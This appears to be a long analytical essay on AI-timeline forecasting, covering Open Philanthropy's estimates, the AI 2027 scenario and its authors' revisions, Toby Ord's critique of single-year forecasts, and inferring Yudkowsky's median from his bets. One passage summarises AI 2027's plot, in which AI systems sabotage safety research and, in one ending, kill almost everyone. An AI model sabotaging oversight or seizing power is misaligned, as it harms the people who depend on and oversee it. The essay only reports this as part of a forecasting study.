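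Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He compared Open Philanthropy to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking ship who announces a 10% chance of sinking within the week while someone else is directing passengers to the lifeboats. He thought this could do more harm than staying silent. But he was objecting to what the organisation said in public, and he could be right even if its grants were planned around human-level AI arriving early.

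An organisation can adopt an official median if its leaders agree on one and tell staff to plan around it, but there is no sign in the exchange that Open Philanthropy did this. An outsider could average the staff's distributions, use Karnofsky's because he was in charge, or use Cotra's because the organisation published it. These methods could give different dates. "About thirty years" fairly summarises Open Philanthropy's best-known report, but not the views of everyone who worked there.

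Open Philanthropy's grants can't establish its median date either. Suppose a funder thinks human-level AI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2036. It can make a grant that helps only if AI arrives by then, or one that helps only if AI arrives later, and it thinks the early grant would do five times as much good if AI arrives when that grant assumes. The expected value is 0.2 × 5 = 1 for the early grant and at most 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the later one, so the funder should make the early grant even though it thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will arrive after 2036 or never.

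In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that AI would probably remain one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas even if he gave it less than a 10% chance of arriving before 2036, but that his higher estimate was important to making it such a high priority. That estimate concerned the early end of his distribution, so someone who agreed with him about 2036 could have made the same choice with a median of 2045 or 2080.

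## AI 2027 and the reduction of a forecast to one year

People remember Cotra's report by its median date. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a widely discussed forecast, also became known by a year, but the year in its title was earlier than its authors' medians. It described month by month how superhuman AI might arrive and what might follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. His co-author Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that an earlier Kokotajlo story about the years up to 2026 had turned out to be a reasonable, if garbled, history of them.

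### The scenario and its date

In the story, AI systems improve mainly at programming until the end of 2026. In early 2027, they come close to doing all the programming at the leading American company, and China steals the company's best model. The systems then speed up AI research so much that within about a year they are far better than the best people at every cognitive task. Staff notice signs that the systems are sabotaging safety research, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the race continues, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down for a few months, changes its methods, and ends up with AIs that do what people want.

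Eli Lifland, another author, explained the choice of year in *50* (2026), an interview on the AXRP podcast. When the team began the first draft in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at most things except long tasks, which require a system to notice its mistakes and change its approach. He believed a few more orders of magnitude of training on such tasks might fix this. He also knew of no benchmark that would still challenge AI systems after 2027.

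By the time AI 2027 came out, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved to 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). By AGI they meant AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They kept the story in 2027 because moving it to 2028 would have taken a lot of rewriting, and all the authors still thought 2027 was one of the most likely years.

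The team published a timelines model with the scenario. Its two versions gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a "superhuman coder", an earlier milestone than AGI. Lifland had built much of the forecast, but his own median for the superhuman coder was 2030 because he thought the model might be missing something.

### Why the most likely year can be unlikely

The mode of an arrival distribution usually comes before its median, partly because a project can run decades late but can't finish before today. Suppose a technology will arrive in 2027 unless something delays it, and five possible problems each have an independent 15% chance of delaying it by a year. The most likely number of delays is zero, so 2027 is the most likely year, but the chance of no delays is only 0.85^5, or 44%. A story set in the most likely year would therefore probably show the technology arriving too early.

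In the interview, Lifland described a related difficulty with detailed scenarios. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, an author who always picks the more likely outcome will never include it, even though it has a 52% chance of happening at least once over two years. A story made entirely of likely steps can therefore be unusually uneventful. The authors tried to include some surprises for this reason, and Lifland thinks they probably included too few.

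In 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord used one of Kokotajlo's probability distributions to show how much information is lost when a forecast is reduced to a single year. The distribution was for the arrival of AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It appears to date from January 2026, when Kokotajlo's median was December 2030. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord also divided the distribution by US presidential term.

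| Presidential term | Chance that this AI arrives during it |
|---|---|
| Current, to January 2029 | 28% |
| Next, to January 2033 | 35% |
| The one after, to January 2037 | 13% |
| Later or never | 24% |

The most likely year falls in the current term, but the next term is the most likely one, because its four years after 2028 add up to a higher probability even though each is individually less likely. The most likely time therefore depends on whether one counts in years or in terms.

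### What one number tells listeners and planners

Ord thinks a single number misleads people in two ways. A listener who hears "four years" will take it to mean something like three to five, when Kokotajlo meant that AI could come anywhere from next year to six presidential terms from now, with a one in five chance that it falls outside that range. Ord says most people treat a named year as the date after which they can complain that the event hasn't happened. A planner who works from the single number will prepare for only one future. Someone who plans only for the next presidential term, because AI is most likely to arrive then, ignores the 28% chance that it arrives before the term begins and the 37% chance that it arrives later or not at all.

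Ord also suspects that some disagreements about dates come from people describing different parts of similar distributions. Someone who says that AI could transform the world within a few years may have much the same forecast as someone who says that it will more likely take ten or twenty. Ord himself believes both statements, and his median is 2038.

Much of the confusion he feared had already happened. In November 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, in which he reported that a White House adviser was annoyed at having been misled. In January 2026 Antena 3 ran a Romanian news report, based on an article in The Guardian, under the headline *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* ("The end is coming later, AI will no longer destroy the world soon"). The report did mention that 2027 had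 been only the most likely date.

The AI Futures Project complained that such coverage compared the year it had originally considered most likely (the mode) with the output of a new model, often one using Lifland's assumptions rather than Kokotajlo's. Comparing medians with medians, Kokotajlo's forecast for AGI had moved about two and a half years later, from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's about three and a half years, from 2031 to January 2035. These changes are large, but the press had made them look larger by mixing modes with medians and AGI with superintelligence.

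Readers of Ord's essay disagreed about what to say instead. One suggested giving the dates by which the chance reaches 25%, 50% and 75%, as American universities do for the test scores of admitted students. On Kokotajlo's distribution these would be roughly 2028, 2030 and 2036. Another reader replied that three numbers would confuse most of his friends even more than two. Ord himself suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. The three dates give more information about the spread, but Ord's sentence is easier to repeat without turning it into a prediction.

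They also disagreed about whether 2027 belonged in the title. One reader found it a bit disingenuous to use the most likely year when the authors' medians were later, and expected people to dismiss the whole subject once 2027 had passed. Lifland thought any year between about the 15th and 85th percentiles was acceptable if the authors were open about it. Someone else argued that forecasters ought to warn people about a serious risk that could come much sooner than they expect, even if it probably won't. An early date can be a fair warning, but only if its probability is stated too. For example, "a one in four chance by the end of 2028" warns people without presenting 2028 as a deadline. A title with only a year leaves out the probability, and it was not until November 2025 that the authors added a note to the scenario's introduction explaining that 2027 was their mode.

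### Revisions in both directions

Kokotajlo's median for AGI fell from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022, before the scenario existed. In 2025 he moved it to 2028, mainly because of an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who tried to estimate the gaps between topping a benchmark and automating real work. By November Kokotajlo was saying "around 2030", because events were running somewhat slower than in the scenario. Lifland moved his forecast to 2033 in July, after corrections to the timelines model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down, and to 2035 in November, because of early results from a replacement model.

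Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved their dates earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, was mainly about an "automated coder". AI reaches this milestone when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

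The AI Futures Project gave several reasons. METR had published a new version of its time-horizon measurements showing faster growth, and newly tested models had continued the fast trend. The authors had previously thought that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now said four months and Lifland 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the task length an automated coder must handle with 80% reliability, from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new rate. About a third of his revision could therefore have come from lowering the requirement rather than from measured progress towards it.

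In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their median dates only slightly earlier but changed how they reached them. They added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. They also stated that their dates now assumed AI would advance as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Some of them had already assumed this without saying so. Anyone who expects regulation or a pause would therefore expect human-level AI to arrive later than these medians.

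A much larger change followed in November, after METR reported on the pace of work at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though it considered anything from 1.3 to three times plausible. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In the new forecasts, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Quickly, There's No Time*, all the authors expected a "superhuman AI researcher", able to take over AI research, to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. Their estimates of the chance that AI would match top experts at virtually everything before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

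| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI matching top experts | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AI matching top experts | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| April 2026 | AI matching top experts | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
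| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Lifland's earlier median for the superhuman AI researcher was about 2030. The last row is not directly comparable with the rows above it, because automating AI research is harder than automating programming and probably easier than matching experts at everything.

### How much the data constrain the model

Revising a forecast often is not a fault in itself. Kokotajlo and Lifland have moved theirs both later and earlier, as people should when they respond to real surprises, whereas the AI Impacts surveys' date for every task only moved earlier. Even a big jump can be consistent. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance by a certain date, and gives a 4% chance to a finding that would raise this to 65%. She is consistent as long as she drops to about 18% if the finding doesn't appear. Kokotajlo had given about a 4% chance to acceleration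 like that seen in 2026.

New evidence can reasonably make a forecaster less certain. When a reader asked whether another year of data would narrow the forecast for the automated coder, a reply on the AI Futures Project blog said it should on average. But if the milestone began to look further away, the uncertainty might grow, because the remaining probability would spread over more years.

A more serious worry is that the model's results depend on assumptions that the data barely test. The most important is that time horizons will grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. Lifland argues that AI will eventually be better than people at tasks of every length, which would make its time horizon infinite. An exponential trend never reaches infinity, so growth must at some point be faster than exponential. He also thinks a system needs far fewer new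 skills to go from hundred-year tasks to five-hundred-year tasks than to go from one-minute tasks to five-minute ones.

If the next doubling takes d months and each one after that takes a fraction r of the time of the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after

d / (1 − r)

months. The current horizon does not appear in this formula. A system that can do ten-hour tasks and one that can do ten-second tasks would reach infinity on the same day if they had the same d and r. The next table takes Kokotajlo's four months for d and varies only r. The authors' actual model measures progress by effective computation and not by the calendar, but the effect is similar.

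| Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for the next four doublings | Time until the horizon is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16 months | never |
| 99% | 15.8 months | 33 years |
| 95% | 14.8 months | 6.7 years |
| 90% | 13.8 months | 3.3 years |
| 85% | 12.7 months | 2.2 years |

After more than a year of new measurements, the predictions of a forecaster who assumed 95% and one who assumed 90% would differ by only a month, and a small error in METR's score for one model could hide the difference. But their dates for an infinite horizon are more than three years apart. Lifland told AXRP that choosing this curve was one of the method's two biggest weaknesses, along with wild disagreement about how long a time horizon an automated coder needs. He set the curve largely by judging how hard various jumps in task length would be, and gave only some weight to how well it fitted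 the past. He gives faster-than-exponential growth a 90% weight in the new model, up from 45% in the 2025 model.

The pseudonymous blogger Titotal published a long critique of the 2025 model. In reply, the authors agreed that a graph they had shared did not represent the model's typical path to a superhuman coder in March 2027. They dropped one of their arguments for faster-than-exponential growth, about the gap between AI systems inside companies and those available to the public. They also accepted that their forecast for one benchmark did not fit well with their forecast for time horizons. They still defended making estimates where they lacked data, arguing that the alternative was worse.

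The August update was a better answer, because it used a quantity with a clearer finish line. "Uplift" is how many times faster programmers at AI companies work with AI than without it. If uplift minus one doubles every d months, then going from today's uplift u to the level U of an automated coder takes

d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

months. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of two today, a doubling time of five months and a requirement of twenty. This gives about 21 months, or May 2028. An uplift of four, the average that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey, would bring the date forward to September 2027. An uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as a lower bound based on a METR study, would delay it to spring 2030. The range is still wide, but far narrower than in the previous table, and better measurements of programmers could narrow it further.

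Kokotajlo was struck that the time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave him nearly the same date, and became slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because he chose the inputs for all three methods, and they share assumptions about how fast computing power and software will improve. The authors acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at the results before setting their inputs, but Lifland did look at those of the simple uplift calculation.

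Kokotajlo and Lifland worked on the same model with the same evidence but did not reach a common median. One commenter on the August update observed that their dates had not drawn closer together even as the earlier one approached. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning, and another reply, apparently from one of his co-authors, described increasing "angst" about it. A forecaster who commented on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* first placed himself between the two men, then looked at his numbers more carefully and decided that he was close to Lifland. He remarked that his views were not very stable on reflection.

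More benchmark results may not settle such differences. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that two people can expect the same scores and still disagree about dates if one of them thinks benchmarks are weaker evidence of progress towards human-level AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam objects to the whole approach on similar grounds. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work. He found that between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time at OpenAI grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict.

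The November revision relies more on METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing than on time horizons. Naam's evidence does not refute the revision directly, because it measures something different and includes little data from Anthropic, which has released less of it. But if AI still struggles with ordinary research tasks, it is harder to believe that AI has caused most of a doubling in the pace of research.

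Mowshowitz thought the new dates had moved in the right direction but gave a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a probability somewhat under 50%. He also asked why anyone had needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months about their own progress. If he is right, the November jump was partly a delayed response to evidence the authors already had in the summer, and their medians at that time were later than that evidence justified.

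The same month, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who has long expected later dates. Kokotajlo put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%, and Erdil put it at about 20%. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, while Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. These dates, for slightly different milestones, were thirteen years apart, but the two agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different and that either one was high enough to require a serious plan.

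## Yudkowsky's unstated median

Unlike Kokotajlo, Lifland and Erdil, who publish their medians, Yudkowsky has usually declined to name a year. But in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, his 2021 attack on Open Philanthropy's 2050 estimate, he granted that his "outward behavior" seemed to reveal a distribution with a median well before 2050. He is a good test case for inferring medians from behaviour because he drew the inference himself and knew far more about his own motives than an outside observer would.

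### Reasons for not naming a year

In the dialogue, the character who speaks for Open Philanthropy asks Yudkowsky whether his implicit distribution has a median. He answers that he has never tried to force his brain to produce one. When Humbali accuses him of expecting AGI earlier than Open Philanthropy does, he gives three reasons for not doing so. He considers naming particular years a harmful habit of thought, he fears that any probabilities he put into words would be "stupider" than the intuitions behind them, and he has found that dwelling on dates is bad for his mental health. He suspects that other people would cope with it less well.

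The worry about putting intuitions into words is plausible. When AI Impacts asked researchers about "every task" and "every occupation", the answers were decades apart, which suggests that the wording of the question affected the dates people gave. Someone with a rough feeling that time is short may plan sensibly, then plan worse after turning the feeling into "2034" and treating that as knowledge. Benson-Tilsen also worried that published probabilities encourage people to copy each other and hide the models behind the numbers, but he gave his numbers anyway.

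Nobody can score an unstated forecast, and "well before 2050" could mean 2030 or 2042. Cotra's readers could find out which of her inputs had failed only because she had published them. During the 2025 argument about what Open Philanthropy had believed, one critic told Yudkowsky that he seemed never to have made concrete public predictions, and that this made it worse for him to criticise people who had.

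Yudkowsky has sometimes given a forecast, though reluctantly. In a Guardian interview from February 2024, quoted by the research blog beSpacific, he said that if he were forced to give probabilities, the time left before AI brings disaster looked "more like five years than 50 years", and could be two years or ten. That forecast centres on about 2029, but human-level AI might arrive some while before the disaster.

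Another of his dates is easy to misread because it is conditional. In the 2021 dialogue he wrote that if AI ends the world using a method as inefficient as gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, the world probably ended before "say 2040(???)". He expected researchers to find something better eventually, so the old method could end the world only if it did so early. He didn't say there how likely he thought it was that AI would end the world this way.

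### Choices that fit no set of dates

Yudkowsky refused to name a median, but he said he must have some implicit distribution, and that if he acted as though he didn't, he must be acting incoherently and defeating his own aims. Any plan works better in some futures than in others. Someone who spends a year on research that will be useful only if AI is at least twenty years away is betting a year's work that it is, even if he has never thought about the odds.

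Inconsistent choices can be self-defeating. Suppose a planner owns two tickets, both payable in 2050. The first pays £1 unless AI arrives before 2040, and the second pays £1 if AI arrives before 2050. A dealer offers to exchange the first ticket for one that pays £1 if AI arrives before 2040. The planner accepts, as someone would if they thought AI would probably arrive before 2040. The dealer then offers to exchange the second ticket for one that pays £1 unless AI arrives before 2050. The planner accepts again, as someone would if they thought AI would probably not arrive before 2050.

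| When AI arrives | Payment from the original tickets | Payment from the new tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2040 | £1 | £1 |
| 2040 to 2049 | £2 | nothing |
| 2050 or later, or never | £1 | £1 |

The new tickets never pay more than the old ones, and they pay £2 less if AI arrives in the 2040s. If the dealer charged a penny for each exchange, the planner would lose money whatever happened. His first choice fits a median before 2040 and his second fits a median after 2050, which are incompatible. A planner who avoids all such combinations of choices acts as if he had consistent probabilities, even if he has never expressed them as numbers.

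This shows that some distribution fits a consistent planner's choices, but not which one. Savage could prove there was only one because he assumed people have preferences between all possible gambles, including those nobody will ever offer them. A real career contains only a few large choices. Each rules out some distributions, but those that remain may have medians decades apart.

### Acting as if and believing

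People can also act as if AI will arrive soon without believing that it will. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky advises anyone without special knowledge to adopt a policy that does not depend on more than two years' warning. Someone whose median is thirty years away could reasonably follow this advice if they expect the warning signs to be unclear until the end, so following it does not show that a person's median is two years away.

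At about nineteen, Yudkowsky had a T-shirt with "Singularity 2005" spray-painted on it, the singularity being the point at which AI far surpasses human abilities. By his own account the date was a target, though anyone who saw the shirt would have taken it for a forecast. He thought people were dying for lack of superintelligence and wanted to build it by 2005, and for all he knew a great effort might succeed. Looking back in 2021, he thought the correct answer to when the singularity would happen had been "I don't know".

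A belief about when human-level AI will arrive should also affect what else a person expects and what would surprise them. Yudkowsky discussed both in online comments in 2013 with Carl Shulman, a researcher who later defended forecasts based on computing power. Other participants identify the two men by calling one Carl and attributing the other's arguments to Eliezer.

Shulman put his median for AI that could do almost anything a human can near the end of the century, assuming no catastrophe stopped progress. He pointed out that sixty years of AI research had benefited from rapidly improving hardware, and that this improvement would probably slow down. He added that progress in games, speech and vision did not seem to be speeding up. He said his estimate was not stable or solid.

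Yudkowsky replied that this seemed "enormously optimistic". He said that if he believed it, he would breathe a sigh of relief and upgrade his cover for cryonics, the freezing of the body after death in the hope of later revival. He would put almost all his time and money into launching CFAR, an organisation that teaches people to reason better, and would write much more about preventing biological catastrophes and limiting global warming. He might still work on making AI safe, because he was better suited to it than to other things, but he would write mainly for his successors.

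An observer would notice his job first, but he might therefore not have changed it. His cryonics policy would have been a better clue. He was about 33, and would almost certainly die before AI came if it was ninety years away. But these are things he said he would do, and even if we believe him, they only help to rule out a median around 2100, not to distinguish 2030 from 2045.

Shulman's case shows why it is risky to infer someone's median date from their job. When Yudkowsky asked him in person for an exact median, Shulman averaged his last several predictions and got 2083. This surprised Yudkowsky, who had thought that dates within their small research community around the Singularity Institute were closer together. He had worked alongside Shulman, evidently without realising that Shulman's median was seventy years away. With a constant hazard rate, that median would still give AI about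 a 23% chance of arriving by 2040, which is enough to justify working on AI safety if the stakes are high.

Yudkowsky and Shulman learned more by comparing their other expectations, which revealed some of the reasons for their different dates. A list of each man's daily activities could not have revealed those reasons. Yudkowsky said that if AGI arrived only in 2120, with no catastrophe to explain the delay, he would conclude that improvements in computer chips had almost stopped within ten or twenty years, that the machine-learning methods used by stock traders had levelled off or remained secret, and that the researcher Anders Sandberg had been wrong about nearly everything to do with uploading, the copying of a human brain into a computer. Shulman answered that chip components were due to reach the size of atoms at about that time anyway, and that Sandberg's own simulation of when uploading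 would come centred on about 2075.

### Reasons that hold at any date

In an earlier interview, the mathematical physicist John Baez wanted to know how long AI would take. He was considering how to help with the ecological crisis, and Yudkowsky first argued that the date should not dominate a career choice like his. Yudkowsky said the survival of intelligent life matters far more than the usual good causes. He also said one more person would make a bigger difference working on the risk from AI, because almost nobody worked on it while millions already worked on the environment. And he thought people should do what they are comparatively good at.

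These reasons apply to AI in 2075 almost as well as to AI in 2035. Suppose that 95% of people with Yudkowsky's values and abilities would do his job if they had an early median, and 85% if they had a late one. Seeing him do it should then multiply the odds that his median is early by only 95/85, or about 1.1. He later said of the interview that he had no logical way of knowing the date and was reluctant to make one up.

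*Timescales Matter*, a blog post in reply, describes a choice that does depend on the date. The writer was deciding between working on AI directly and recruiting people to think carefully about humanity's future. If AGI was likely within a couple of decades, long-term outreach would probably produce results too late. If it was unlikely within the century, working on AGI would probably be pointless. One commenter compared this to a strategy game in which a player first builds up research capacity and later races for the finish. He thought a median of 2030 was annoyingly close to the borderline between the two, though his own was nearer 2050.

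A choice like this can still mislead an observer. Someone with a late median may work on AI safety directly because they think the research has to be done in sequence and can't be sped up by recruiting more people later. Another commenter pointed out that later AI will run on better hardware and may become powerful faster, which makes a late date a reason for more safety research. Yudkowsky had also spent two years writing about rationality, which looks like outreach suited to a late median. He told Baez that a large part of his motive was to cure people of the usual mistakes before they tried to think about AI.

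An observer can even be wrong about what someone chose. A reader of *Timescales Matter* asked its writer how he had decided on research into safe AI instead of outreach. He answered that he hadn't committed himself and wasn't doing much of that research.

### The bet with Bryan Caplan

The most precise evidence of Yudkowsky's timeline is a bet with Caplan (2017), an economist who had won all his public bets. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, because Yudkowsky could not collect after the end of the world. Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that nobody has aligned with human values has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface on that date, or if someone has deliberately used an AI under their control to end the world.

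Let p be Yudkowsky's probability that he will never have to repay because AI has ended the world. Let r be his real discount rate, the yearly rate, after inflation, at which he values present money above future money. With thirteen years between the payments, he gains on average if

100 > 200 × (1 − p) / (1 + r)^13,

which rearranges to

p > 1 − (1 + r)^13 / 2.

Nine years later, *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) announced a second bet on the same terms, with Greg Colburn. Caplan paid Colburn $250 for a promise of $500, also adjusted for inflation and due at the start of 2030. The bet had less than four years to run, which the table rounds up to four.

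| Real discount rate | Lowest p at which Yudkowsky gains (13 years) | Lowest p at which Colburn gains (4 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 4% | 17% | 42% |
| 5.5% | no minimum | 38% |
| 10% | no minimum | 27% |

At a discount rate of 5.5%, the bet would be slightly profitable for Yudkowsky even if he were certain the world would survive. Caplan described his side as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that level, since otherwise he could double his money without betting. Colburn's threshold depends much less on the discount rate because he has to repay so soon.

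The economist Scott Sumner asked how the first bet differed from any other loan, since nobody repays a mortgage after the world ends either. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed $100 elsewhere at a real rate of 3%, he would have owed about $147 in 2030 instead of $200, and would also have kept the money if the world ended, so the ordinary loan is better for him whatever p is. Someone who accepts Caplan's terms when cheaper credit is available must have a reason besides the money, and the formula can't recover their probability. A critic made the same objection to a larger bet of Colburn's, for €10,000, saying he could have borrowed that sum and repaid about €15,000 after four years.

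One commenter thought the biggest question was whether both men or their heirs would remember to settle the bet in 2030. If Yudkowsky gave a 10% chance that they wouldn't, the threshold at a 2% discount rate would fall from 35% to 28%. Another commenter observed that the sum was trivial for someone who claimed to have a view about the most important event in history.

Even without these complications, the bet is about extinction rather than arrival. AI must arrive before it can cause extinction, so someone who gives extinction by 2030 a 35% chance must give the arrival of AI capable of causing it by then at least a 35% chance. If they think such AI, once it arrives, has an 80% chance of killing everyone by the deadline, their chance of arrival is 35/80, or about 44%. But someone who expected harmless human-level AI by 2025 would have refused the bet.

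A 35% chance of arrival by 2030 would also be compatible with very different medians. If the hazard rate were constant from 2017, the median would be around the end of 2037. Someone who thought that existing methods would either succeed by 2030 or fail for generations could give the same 35% and have a median of 2080.

Yudkowsky's stated motive weakens the inference further. In a comment the day the bet appeared, he said he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against the program AlphaGo beating the Go champion Lee Sedol and one against Donald Trump winning the presidency. Caplan kept winning his bets, so Yudkowsky asked him to bet that the world would survive, hoping to exploit Caplan's tendency to win and his own tendency to lose. The terms required Caplan to mention this when he announced the bet.

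Yudkowsky stressed that the idea behind the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance". But he added that people might draw conclusions from the fact that, when he was joking to himself about what to ask for, survival until 2030 had seemed the most he could reasonably request. That does suggest he felt time was short, though the evidence is the date that occurred to him, not the $100. In the same year MIRI, where he worked, reported that its researchers' combined estimate was a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not have arrived by 2035. He may have expected it earlier than his colleagues did, but their estimate is another reason not to infer from the bet that he thought extinction by 2030 was more likely than not.

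An older bet of Yudkowsky's specifies no date. A commenter said he paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 in return for $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a superintelligent AI that is not aligned with human values and the world survives. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky would expect to profit if he gives this outcome less than a 1% chance. He could believe that whether his median date for human-level AI was 2020 or 2200.

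Caplan argues from their behaviour that people who predict doom don't mean it. He says he has never met one who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, which he thinks they would obviously do if they took their view seriously. This argument has some force against a person who is nearly certain of extinction within a few years. But someone who borrowed heavily while putting the chance of extinction by 2030 at 40% would, by their own estimate, have a 60% chance of living through the 2030s in debt. People who hope to prevent the disaster may also have better uses for their time and credit than enjoying themselves. And a person who expects AI soon but thinks it will go well lacks this reason to borrow, so the absence of debt is poor evidence of when someone expects AI to arrive.

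Both sides of a bet on economic growth can expect to collect if they win. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet made in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that US output per person would grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033, measured from its previous peak. The economist Benjamin Moll and an ally staked $240,000 that it would not.

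At these odds, MacAskill's side gains on average if the chance of such growth is above 20%, and Moll's gains if it is below 20%. But MacAskill's side may already be rich if the boom happens, so the winnings would matter less to them. If money is worth half as much to them in a boom, they need a chance of at least 1/3 to justify the bet. The bet also gives only one point on a probability distribution, not its median. Finding a median this way would take even odds and a series of deadlines, as in the equal-prize test.

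### Reading a date from a life

During the 2025 argument over Open Philanthropy, a reader tried to infer Yudkowsky's median from the public record. The reader started with his 2021 admission and added a remark from December 2022 that parents conceiving then might have a "fair chance" of their child living to see kindergarten. A 2023 article mentioned the grief of a parent who thinks her daughter won't get to grow up. Yudkowsky had also bet on the prediction site Manifold, at up to 40%, that AI would wipe out humanity by 2030. The reader settled on 2029, with a wide range on both sides, and asked whether Yudkowsky would accept this as his "doctrine". The question was partly a complaint that Yudkowsky had reduced Open Philanthropy's views to one date in the same way.

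The result agrees well with the five years he had given the Guardian in early 2024. But most of this evidence is things he said, and it is rather imprecise. A "fair chance" could be 30% or 70%. A 40% chance of extinction by 2030 would put the median date for extinction after 2030, although human-level AI could arrive earlier. The reader showed that someone's remarks can predict well what he will say when pressed, which is different from inferring a date from what he does.

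An implied median is more useful as a check on a person's plans. Suppose someone says that human-level AI is probably fifty years away but turns down every project that needs more than ten years. They should change either the date or their plans, unless the short projects would do much more good if AI came early. Yudkowsky made a similar comparison in 2013 when he described how he would live if AI were ninety years away. He could see that he was living differently without having to name an exact date.

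When people look back at their choices, they may infer a date for AGI that had little influence on those choices. Yudkowsky decided at sixteen that AGI would matter enormously, and a few years later he hoped to build it by 2005. He kept working on AI after giving up that hope. A career that began for one reason and continued for others can easily look in retrospect like a plan based on a date.

Yudkowsky's admission of a median "well before 2050" may have come from intuition rather than from his behaviour. Elsewhere in the dialogue he refers to his "unspoken median" and to an intuitive sense of how long events might take, with room for error in both directions. That sense is the more likely source, because his job would have made sense with almost any median this century.

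A reader discussing the Baez interview recalled something that would be better evidence, though he wasn't sure of the details. He thought Yudkowsky had once said that he spent about half his planning effort on scenarios where the singularity came before 2040, and half on scenarios where it came later. If so, Yudkowsky's planning implied a median of about 2040, provided he thought an hour was equally well spent on early and late scenarios.

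## How AI safety workers divide their effort

Yudkowsky may have split his planning effort evenly between scenarios before and after 2040, and an observer could look for a similar split across a whole field. Roughly 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, on research and policy meant to stop advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Some of their plans, such as methods for monitoring the models that companies already sell, will help mainly if AI arrives within a few years. Others, such as founding a new field of research, may take ten years to produce results. A field's split could be better evidence than one person's career, because personal tastes and talents partly average out. But inferring a date from the split requires a model of how effort turns into results.

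### The best split

Suppose a planner directs all of a field's effort and picks a cut-off date. She gives a share s of the effort to work that helps only if human-level AI arrives before the cut-off, and the rest to work that helps only if it arrives later. Neither kind of work matters if it never arrives, so let p be her probability that it arrives before the cut-off, given that it arrives at some point.

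Her best split depends on how quickly extra work becomes less useful. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that when a problem is so poorly understood that its difficulty is uncertain by several powers of ten, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the effort. Going from 10 to 100 years of research then helps as much as going from 100 to 1,000, and the value of one more year is proportional to 1/x, where x is the total years of research so far.

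Let w be the stakes weight of a given percentage increase in effort, for early arrival relative to late. The planner wants to maximise

p × w × log(s) + (1 − p) × log(1 − s).

At the best split, she gains nothing by moving an hour from one kind of work to the other. That means p × w / s equals (1 − p) / (1 − s), which gives

s = p × w / (p × w + 1 − p).

Suppose a planner divides effort between early and late arrival of human-level AI, giving each a share proportional to its probability times its stakes. An observer finds that 80% of the effort goes to early arrival. If the stakes are equal, the planner's probability of early arrival is 80%. If the stakes are four times as high for early arrival, it is 50%, and if they are twelve times as high, it is 25%.

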